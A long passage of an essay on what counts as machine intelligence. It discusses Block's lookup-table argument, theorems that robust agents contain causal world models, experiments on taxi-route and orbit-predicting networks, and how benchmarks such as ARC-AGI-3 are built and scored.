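*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, and that its internal process is irrelevant. But Block extends his example from conversation to all behaviour. Suppose a robot's eyes work like film cameras and send it pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of possible sequences of them in a given time. A table could therefore pair every sequence with the movement a person would make.

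Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, whereas Legg and Hutter, Chollet and others want to compare systems by degree. His example still matters to them, because a scale that ranks a lookup table near the top does not measure what most people mean by intelligence.

### How large the table would be

Block estimates the size of his own machine. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

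(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

He also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the other person might say. The number of possibilities then depends only on that person's 50 sentences and falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), shows that a lookup table would also be too large for a much simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. He imagines giving the numbers to a person who cannot add, along with a book, Book A. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and so on until they reach the sum and copy it out. This person is plainly not adding. But Book A could not exist, because it would need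 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

A partial table would not help. In 2009, Levesque put the practical limit at about 10²⁰ entries, and the chance that a table of that size would include a randomly chosen list of twenty numbers is 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

Book B gives the same sums and would fit in a pamphlet. It contains a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, with instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard the word "addition". He concludes that nobody could give the right sums in this test without really adding.

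Book B also contains a table, so the two books must differ in some other way. Levesque considers an intermediate case where a device stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers and a book explains how to use it repeatedly and keep track of the carrying. He counts this as addition, done in base ten billion instead of base ten. Someone who used the device only to look up a single pair would not be adding. For Levesque, what matters is that the procedure breaks a question into parts and would need only small changes to handle longer lists.

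He then argues that if nobody can fake these sums, nobody could fake an unlimited conversation, which is much more complicated. This argument is convincing for lookup tables but less so for other tricks, because a sum has only one right answer, while a vague reply often passes in conversation, as ELIZA showed.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest conversation that a table could cover. In outline,

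longest conversation = log₂(number of bits the machine can store) / (bits per second of conversation)

He assumes 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, or about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. For the larger machines, he assumes one bit in every cube with sides of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which he calls a gross overestimate.

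| Memorising machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| Ten times as wide as that | 37.2 seconds |
| As large as light signals allow within the conversation | about 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A machine the size of the universe could store about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, and a conversation reaches 610 bits in 36.6 seconds. Making the machine ten times as wide would give it a thousand times the volume, but would extend the conversation it could handle by only 0.6 seconds.

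In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that doubling the length of a conversation squares the number of entries in the table, while the storage and time that an efficient program needs might only quadruple. Since a table could in principle pass a test of any fixed length, he argues that a serious claim about what computers cannot do must be a claim about efficient programs.

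Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible. If being intelligent just means being able to respond sensibly, then not even an imaginary machine could respond sensibly without being intelligent. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber's limits would not apply there, because they depend on the assumption that a given volume can hold only a limited amount of information.

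Block's point is sound against an analysis of what the word "intelligence" means. It has less force against Carnap's kind of definition, which only has to be useful to science, because a concept can be useful even if it gives odd results for things that cannot exist, such as Block's enormous machine. But small tables do exist, so this reply does not cover them. A complete guide to noughts and crosses would fit in a booklet, and anyone who followed it would never lose. To exclude tables, an examiner has to draw questions from a range too large for any table to store.

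### Requiring a small program

In the late 1990s David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding a second requirement to Turing's test. A machine would have to converse well using a program much shorter than a list of the possible conversations. They reasoned that a program can be that short only if it uses regularities in the subject, and they regarded finding such regularities as part of understanding.

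This requirement separates Levesque's two books, provided we measure what each system actually stores rather than its Kolmogorov complexity. Book A's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than Book B's, because a short program could print all of Book A by going through every list of twenty numbers and computing its sum.

Block discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who would call a system intelligent only if it responds sensibly without needing an exponentially growing search. Block answers that this gives up judging systems by their behaviour, because it sets a condition on what happens inside them. He is right, but someone who defines intelligence as prediction can accept such a condition. The Hutter Prize, for instance, counts the length of the decompression program.

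Block also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone that growth long enough to be practical. If postponing it is enough, some memorising machines may qualify. A machine doesn't have to converse perfectly to match people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. A modest stock of recorded conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. Going by Shieber's figures, the recordings could cover very little of what a judge might say, so the machine would need the tricks for nearly all its replies.

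Block then imagines a computer that calculates the movement of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. It solves the same equations again and again, so the amount of computation need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent, but admits he has not fully argued for this. The example is much less persuasive than the table, because the computer simulates everything that happens in your brain when you think.

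It is also unclear how small a program should be. For the sums of two single digits, a table of 100 entries may be about as short as any program. A well-read person has more stored in her head than an ignorant one, and we would not want to call her less intelligent for it. It therefore makes more sense to compare a system's size with that of the table it would replace than to set one size limit for every system.

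### Calling the table intelligent

People who define intelligence by performance can accept that the table is intelligent. If you play chess against a complete table of good moves, your chances of winning are the same as against any other opponent that makes those moves.

Legg and Hutter's formula must give a lookup table and a thinker the same score if they always act alike, because it describes an agent only by the probability of each action after each possible history. They also argue that a small brain would not make a rat more intelligent, which implies that a large memory should not make a table less intelligent.

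Block answers that we already accept that good performance can mislead. In his example, a man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Both opponents face brilliant play, but nobody who knew the method would call Jones brilliant. One of Block's colleagues told him that this really happened.

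We withdraw our praise when we learn how Jones did it. But we could also expose him by asking him to play one grandmaster alone, whereas Block's machine would pass any further test of the permitted length. Calling the table intelligent does little harm if we want to know what a system will do, because a table of any generality cannot exist. It does more harm if we want to know how intelligence works, since the table and the thinker succeed for completely different reasons.

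### Crediting whoever filled in the table

A natural response is that the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the answers. Block compares his machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies because an intelligent person composed them. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question first, while the programmers wrote their answers before anyone asked one. Chollet similarly attributes Deep Blue's skill at chess to the intelligence of the people who made it.

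Block accepts that a machine designed by people can be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the solutions it found would be its own, just as our thoughts are our own although our parents produced us. To decide whether an answer was the machine's own, he would ask whether anybody had already thought of that particular answer.

But the source of the answers cannot be what makes the table unintelligent. Block says in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without any programmer. The objection to it is that its processing is so elementary. A computer could also fill in the table by simulating a person in detail in every possible conversation and recording the replies, in which case no human being would have thought of the puns.

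Two identical tables, one compiled by scholars and one produced by accident, would have the same abilities, so a definition that measures present ability has to treat them alike. A table's history still explains why its answers are good and is a reason to admire whoever compiled it.

### Tables that copy learners

A lookup table never changes, but it can copy a learner's behavior if its entries cover everything that might happen during the learning. A definition based on learning therefore does not automatically exclude tables.

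Suppose there are eight switches and exactly one of them works a lamp. An efficient learner turns on four. If the lamp lights, it turns on two of those four, and if not, two of the others. After one more trial it has found the right switch. No method can guarantee to find it in fewer than three trials, because two results, each either lit or dark, can distinguish only four switches. Here are some of the learner's moves, written as a table:

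| Results so far | Next move |
|---|---|
| None | Turn on 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Lit | Turn on only 1 and 2 |
| Dark | Turn on only 5 and 6 |
| Lit, dark | Turn on only 3 |
| Lit, dark, dark | Answer: switch 4 |

The complete table has seven lines for experiments and eight for answers. A device that followed it would perform the same experiments as the learner and find the cause in the same three trials.

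The same is true of any agent over a limited number of steps, because whatever happens inside the agent, it behaves as a function from what has happened so far to what it does next. If the environment can respond in k ways at each step and the agent acts T times without using chance, its table needs

1 + k + k² + … + k^(T−1)

entries. With two possible responses and 20 steps, that is about a million, and with 300 steps it is about 10⁹⁰. For an agent that uses chance, each entry would hold the probabilities of its actions, and the histories would have to include what it had done so far. The table reproduces the agent's curiosity, its mistakes and the way it corrects them. No test of limited length that looks only at behaviour can therefore tell a learner from every possible table.

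A test with no time limit would exclude finite tables, because they all run out eventually. Block answers that people run out too, since no one could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. He agrees that a person could probably go on indefinitely if she had unlimited memory and never died, but points out that this is a claim about the mechanisms in her head. Levesque's reason for saying that Book B teaches addition is a claim of the same kind. With 1,024 switches, the learner's rule is still to turn on half of the remaining candidates each time, while the table grows from 15 lines to 2,047.

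### What each definition gives a table

The definitions treat a table of answers differently from a table that copies a learner's responses.

| Definition | Table of all the answers to one task | Table that copies a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | Perfect score | Same as the learner |
| Universal intelligence | Low, because it covers one task | Almost the same as the learner, if the table is long enough |
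| Chollet's learning efficiency | Almost zero | Same as an efficient learner, and sometimes higher than a slow one |
| Efficiency in finding causes | Needs no trials | Same as the learner |
| Weakness | Same as the rule that gives those answers | Same as the learner's policy |

A complete lookup table has a log loss of zero, the best possible. We can penalize it only by adding the length of the predictor to its losses, as a fair measure of compression does. Tjøstheim and Stephens could also argue that the table lacks general intelligence because it cannot apply a prediction in a new context, but a larger table could include that context.

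Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a finite lookup table can score as close as we like to any agent, including AIXI, which has the highest possible score. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so the reward left after step T shrinks towards zero as T grows. The environments' weights also have a finite sum, so a table that copies AIXI for enough steps misses as little of the weighted reward as we choose. No program can compute AIXI's moves in general, but a computer could store a finite table of them if it had enough memory and someone could supply the entries.

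Chollet's formula was meant to deny credit for answers that developers supply. Suppose the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and a learner starts with a table of all the right answers. Someone who had the table could find the short program by running all programs of the right length until one reproduced the answers. Apart from the fixed instructions for this search, they would need only about 10 bits, to specify the length. The table therefore already contains about 990 of the 1,000 bits, so

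P ≈ 0.99, GD ≤ 0.01, score ≤ 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.01

whereas the learner called Quick scored 0.50. A table that holds only the answers from training does no better, because it fails on the new situations in the test and never reaches the required skill.

By contrast, a table that copies Quick scores 0.50, as Quick does. It pairs every possible course of lessons with the program Quick would write after that course. The table contains solutions to a vast number of games, but finding the right one still takes the information in the lessons, and its priors are no greater than Quick's.

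A lookup table that copies Slow scores higher than Slow, although it receives the same 100 lessons and performs no better. To find the right entry, the table has to keep a record of all the lessons so far, so the formula counts the information in each lesson only once. This gives the table an experience of 0.8, compared with 2.4 for Slow, and a score of 0.50, compared with 0.19. The difference arises because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't take into account how much a system stores or how long it would take to use it.

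Counting trials does not exclude tables either, as the lamp showed. A table that already lists the right switch needs no trials, so an examiner has to choose the switch after the table is complete. A table can also answer questions about interventions. For the barometer, it could store the chance of a storm after a low reading and the chance after someone pushes the needle down. To exclude such a table, we would have to require the system to contain a causal model, for instance one that represents the effect of pressure on storms once and uses it for every question.

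In Bennett's terms, the stored list of four sums is a strong hypothesis. But a list of all sixteen sums allows exactly the same lines as addition, so the list and the rule are equally weak. A table therefore does worse than the rule on weakness only if it is incomplete. Bennett also wants an adaptable system to use little energy, which would count against a very large table.

Wang's definition excludes complete tables most clearly, because a device that already has every answer and enough time to find it is not short of knowledge or resources. He would say that such a table, like the program that sorts lists, has no intelligence at all.

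### Tables that predict text

Researchers have built partial lookup tables from large collections of text, although nobody can build a complete table of conversations. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues described Infini-gram, which can look up word sequences of any length in up to 5 trillion tokens. It predicts the next token solely by finding the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the collection and counting what followed it there. On text written by people, its first choice was right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a table limited to sequences of five tokens.

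Infini-gram's accuracy of 47 per cent shows that much ordinary prediction needs only a good memory. It was most often right when it found a long match, as it would in a familiar quotation or a standard legal notice. When Liu and colleagues used stored matches to help generate new text, it sometimes produced an irrelevant word and went off topic. A single bad prediction has little effect on an average score, but in generated text every later word has to follow from it.

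Other researchers have combined stored text with a neural network. A nearest-neighbour language model records the network's internal state at each point in a collection of text, along with the token that came next. When it meets a new text, it finds the most similar recorded states and mixes their tokens into the network's own forecast:

p(next token) = λ · p(from stored neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(from the network)

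Here λ sets how much weight the stored neighbours receive. Unlike Infini-gram, this method can use a passage that is similar in meaning but worded differently.

Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush tested such models in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024). Adding the stored neighbours improved text prediction and helped with tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable, where similar wording usually means a similar answer. It did not help with questions that required combining several facts. The models still gave wrong answers even when the researchers made sure the models retrieved the right information. A stored neighbour can supply one of the facts, but the answer may not come after any passage in the collection.

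These results concern tables of stored text that contribute directly to the final forecast. In January 2026, researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University described Engram, which instead looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table and passes the results to the network for further processing. Engram did better on tests of knowledge than a model with the same number of parameters that used the same amount of computation, and it improved even more on some reasoning tests. According to the researchers, the network no longer has to use its early layers to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more of it for reasoning.

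## Whether accurate prediction requires knowing the causes

Students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest marks. Lange and Kording give this as an example of a misleading correlation, which arises because able students both finish sooner and do better. A forecaster who knows only the correlation can predict marks from homework hours as long as the school carries on as before. If the school halves everyone's homework, she will predict a rise in marks, which probably won't happen.

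If a system must represent causes to predict well across enough situations, a demanding test of prediction also tests causal knowledge. The definitions based on predictive accuracy and on efficiency in learning causes would then differ mainly in how quickly a system should have learned. If a system can predict well without representing causes, the two definitions will rank some real systems differently.

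The theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 is much weaker than people often claim. They cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but the "model" in the theorem can be a rule to do the same thing in every state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can simply sense and react. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved two stronger theorems against his view.

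### Decisions that stay good after interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it keeps making good decisions when those surroundings change in many ways. They measured decisions by regret, the difference between the payoff the agent can expect and the most that any agent could expect.

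The changes are interventions that act on a variable regardless of the values of the others, such as holding a barometer's needle down or reversing its readings. An experimenter may also choose between interventions at random, with known probabilities. If we know the payoffs and the best decision under every such change, we can work out the causal graph of all the variables that influence the payoff, and its probabilities. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the model we recover has small errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal links.

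The proof works by finding the point at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose a ferry captain earns 1 for sailing in calm weather, loses 1 for sailing in a storm and gets nothing for staying in port. He cannot see the sky or any instruments. An imaginary experimenter tells him that she has held the barometer's needle down with probability q, and has otherwise created a storm. If p is the chance of a storm when someone holds the needle down, his expected gain from sailing is

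q(1 − 2p) − (1 − q)

The needle has no effect on the weather, so p is 0.31, as on any other day. Sailing gains the captain 0.38 on average when q is 1 and loses him 1 when q is 0. A good captain switches from staying in port to sailing where the average gain from sailing is zero, at q = 1/(2 − 2p) ≈ 0.725, so anyone who sees where he switches can calculate p. A captain who believed that the needle causes storms, and so put p at 0.72, would stay in port whatever q was.

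The experimenter then repeats this with other interventions. She fixes every variable except one and finds out how that one responds when she changes each of the others in turn. The variables that affect it are its direct causes. She starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff, such as the storm, and works back through their causes. Richens and Everitt used this method to recover causal models from agents' decisions in simulations of 1,000 small environments.

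They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. This is true of the captain and of anyone forecasting tides, so the theorem applies directly to prediction. They expect it to extend to agents whose actions change their surroundings, but the proof does not cover such agents. They also assume that the best decision depends on the environment. If staying in port were always best, the captain's choice would reveal nothing about the weather. The theorem has exceptions, such as environments where a cause happens to leave the average payoff unchanged, but the probability that a randomly chosen environment is an exception is zero.

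The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She cannot experiment by making random decisions. To judge which patients are most at risk, she has to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

The causal hierarchy theorem implies that records of an undisturbed system are almost never enough to determine what interventions would do. Richens and Everitt show that the effects of interventions can almost always be worked out from the best decisions under those interventions.

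The theorem requires good decisions under every intervention of this kind on every variable, which is far more than any real system achieves. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that could handle fewer changes would still need some causal knowledge, but less. The theorem is also about the information in an agent's decisions, not how the agent works. A lookup table listing the best decision for every intervention would contain a causal model in this sense, because an observer could calculate the graph from its entries.

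The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that can relearn after each change. After a year of lighter homework, the forecaster of marks could fit a new pattern and predict well again without knowing why marks had stayed the same. She would need new data after every change, so she would be considered less intelligent if we defined intelligence as efficiency in learning.

### Agents that can reach many goals

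*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change their surroundings. The environment's rules stay the same, but the agent must be able to reach many different goals. The paper proves that such an agent must contain a world model, defined here as an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

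A goal is a series of steps, possibly with alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ is the estimate we can extract from the agent's choices, then

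|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 80 per cent as well as possible. The estimate is then within 0.08 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and within 0.025 if it can handle 1,001.

The proof obtains the estimate by giving the agent a choice of two goals. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door ten times. The first goal is met if the door opens at most r times, and the second if it opens more than r times. The two goals require different first moves, so the robot's first move shows which it chose. When r is small, a capable robot chooses "more than r", and as r rises it eventually switches to "at most r". If a perfect robot switches at r = 7, the door must open on roughly 65 to 74 per cent of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would narrow to about one percentage point.

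An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to give the result it wants, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from this agent's choices.

They also tried their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

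The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. The second assumption is false wherever an agent can do irreversible damage. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to less general agents than the original theorem required. But a proof that an agent's choices contain a world model does not establish that the agent uses one to plan.

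This kind of world model also contains less than a full causal model, because it covers the effects of the agent's own actions but not necessarily how things that change together affect one another. If none of a robot's actions moves a barometer's needle, the robot could reach every goal open to it without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

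### Learning to experiment by watching

Neither theorem explains how an agent could acquire its model. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, without acting, but this may teach them more than correlations. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider whether someone could become a scientist just by reading a textbook of past experiments. They argue that the reader need not learn every cause from the book if she learns how to experiment and use the results, and can then do experiments of her own.

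A network learned to imitate an expert using only records of what the expert did and saw. The expert worked on systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. For each system, the expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects and then chose the best action for raising a target variable. In all the records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in systems where E depended mainly on D. It ran the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value or following the correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a cue showed which five mattered, the network also learned to experiment on those five when it had not seen that combination of variables before.

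After reading a few examples with explanations, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could also use a strategy of experimenting in new cases. These results show that a model can learn, without acting, a method for finding causes, but it still has to act to find the causes in a new system. The five-variable experiments used simple systems and an expert whose behaviour was always close to the best possible.

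Text also records other people's interventions. A medical journal reports what happened to patients whom doctors randomly assigned to take a drug, and a repair manual describes what happens if you cut a wire. A model that predicts such passages well is predicting the results of interventions, so the limits on learning from records of undisturbed systems do not apply to it directly.

Willig and colleagues object that language models merely recite the causal knowledge in their data, so we should not expect them to generalise. The link from D to E is evidence that this is not true of everything that learns passively, because the network had never seen an example of that link. But text covers only the experiments that people have done and written about, so a model has to generalise from those to predict the result of any other intervention.

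### Valid routes from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to give directions in Manhattan without showing them a map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a series of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes in simulated traffic, and another from random drives.

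All three networks almost always predicted a legal turn. For journeys that were not in the training data, between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the first network were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks recognised when two routes had reached the same place. Two drivers who reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination can take the same onward routes. They also replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns, as a road closure might require.

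| Training routes | Recognises the same place | Valid with no detours | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random drives | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the city maps implied by the networks' directions. Even the map from the network trained on random drives had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional random errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added such errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting map was much more accurate.

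Predicting a legal next step can require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are seldom full.

### Orbits without gravity

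Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its forecasts for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

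They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system. Its answers for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's answers. From five samples, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's, and three did not involve distance. When a comparison model was given the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its answers in every sample.

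Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb that did not carry over to the new task. They found something similar in a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict a legal move, which was all that its original training rewarded.

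King notes that AlphaFold, too, predicts accurately without an explicit theory. Richens and Everitt cite a study that found AlphaFold had not improved understanding of how proteins fold.

### Replies to the taxi and orbit studies

One reply is that the taxi networks that failed were trained on too narrow a range of routes. Learning to recover from a wrong turn would not help a network predict shortest routes, since they contain no wrong turns. The network trained on random drives, which included many turns that no sensible driver would make, coped with detours much better. It also had the most data, but quantity alone does not explain the difference. The network trained on routes in traffic was the same size as the shortest-route network and learned from over ten times as many routes (31 million), yet it coped with detours no better.

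Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two Othello networks from earlier research. When they forced the networks to make unusual moves, the one trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on artificial games kept playing legally almost without error. But training on random drives did not give the taxi network a coherent map. It could handle many detours, yet it still failed to identify half the cases in which two routes had reached the same place.

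The orbit study also has a weakness, because the network received only the planets' positions, and the force on a planet cannot be calculated from these alone. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but the mass hardly affects the path, since a heavier planet needs a proportionately greater force to move in the same way. The planets' pull on one another might have made it possible to infer their masses, but the simulations left it out. The missing information may explain some of the network's errors, but it does not explain why the network's laws did not depend on distance or why they changed from one sample to the next.

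*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network did not learn Newton's law even with so much data. It focuses on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to prefer some patterns to others when several fit. If changing these biases is enough to produce the right law, the failure comes from that network's design and not from learning by prediction in general.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks. In 2022 Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in a network they had trained to predict Othello moves. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the position was unlike anything in its training. Richens and Everitt compare this to having a causal model. Researchers who examined an Othello network in 2024 described its calculations as a bag of heuristics. Both could be accurate, because many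 separate rules could together track most of a board.

None of these networks is a frontier model, but Vafa and colleagues' taxi study also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. However, when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about further clues were consistent in only 21 per cent of cases. Much stronger models have appeared since that result in 2024. They are harder to test in this way because they were trained on so much text. A model may have learned Newton's law from a textbook, so stating the law does not show whether the model could have inferred it from data on orbits or would apply it to an unfamiliar problem.

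Researchers also disagree about what a frontier model would need in order to have a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and it does not require a world model to capture every aspect of an environment. A network that tracks only the legal moves in Othello has a partial world model by that standard, but has failed to learn the board by Vafa and colleagues' standard.

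The 2025 theorem gives some reason to expect capable AI agents to have world models. An agent that reliably completed many kinds of long programming tasks would probably contain a good model of how its programs behave. But real software does not meet the theorem's assumptions, and an agent that did well on those tasks might have no comparable model of anything else.

### How the range of situations decides the answer

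The theorems and the experiments are compatible because they concern different ranges of situations. The network trained on shortest routes predicted well until someone forced it off those routes, whereas the theorems describe agents that would still do well after such a change. Someone can be completely wrong about what causes storms and still forecast them just as accurately from a barometer, as long as nobody tampers with it. An agent that has to reach many distant goals in one stable environment must know what its own actions do. An agent needs the full causal model only if it must do well under every intervention without retraining.

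Anyone who defines intelligence as predictive accuracy therefore has to decide which interventions the predictions must cover. Forecasting a harbour's tides in an ordinary year involves no intervention, but forecasting them after engineers build a barrier across its mouth involves one. A system might get the second forecast right without understanding why barriers change tides, because it has stored the effects of similar barriers. The more interventions an examiner can choose from, the harder it is to predict accurately without knowing the causes.

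The examiner also has to give interventions enough weight. The forecaster who thinks the needle causes storms loses about half a bit more than her better-informed colleague on each day that someone pushes the needle down. If that happens on one day in a thousand, her average loss rises by only 0.0005 bits a day, less than a thousandth of what they both lose on ordinary days. Their scores averaged over everyday records would therefore be almost equal.

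## What current tests measure and how AI systems score

Most tests of AI systems are fixed lists of questions with known answers, so they reward predictive accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a collection of hard questions written by academic specialists. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

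A few tests follow Legg and Hutter in measuring reward across many environments. Legg and Veness's test samples random programs. The AGI Society describes another test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, that uses a program to generate the environments and can test agents of very different speeds.

Tests of learning efficiency give a system an unfamiliar task and measure how much experience it needs. The first two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles give every solver the same few examples. The third, ARC-AGI-3, counts the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game.

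### Why fixed questions cannot detect stored answers

A lookup table can pass any fixed list of questions, so examiners usually keep the questions private. This stops a system from storing the exact answers, but it helps little if the private questions closely resemble public ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, thinks developers have got round its first two sets of puzzles in this way, whether they meant to or not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its new test, describes a simple method. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of puzzles, the model has practised on puzzles similar to almost any private one.

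The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. The foundation's instructions did not name the test or say which number meant which colour, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training data evidently included many ARC puzzles, but this evidence does not show how much of its score depended on them.

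ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first set and 90.4 per cent on the second. In 2020 the best entry in a public contest had solved about 20 per cent of the first set. Better reasoning and practice on similar puzzles could both have contributed to the improvement, but the scores don't show how much either did.

### Games without instructions

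ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Its games show a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

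The designers tried to rely only on basic knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as knowledge of objects. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games were different enough. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

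There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls semi-private because the models' owners might see them during testing. It keeps the other 55 for its own competition. It also released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. The program is a lookup table, which shows why ARC Prize refuses to treat scores on the public games as evidence of general intelligence.

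Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2026) summarised this as "Humans score 100%". That is true of people as a group, since somebody solved every game, but many players failed.

### How the score is formed

Every move, click or undo that a player sends to the game counts as an action. Thinking does not count, and neither does a model's use of tools outside the game. For each completed level,

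level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle numbers. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent. An uncompleted level scores zero.

The square penalises trial and error. In a trial contest in the summer of 2025, the two best entries won levels by trying as many actions as possible, and the better one scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games.

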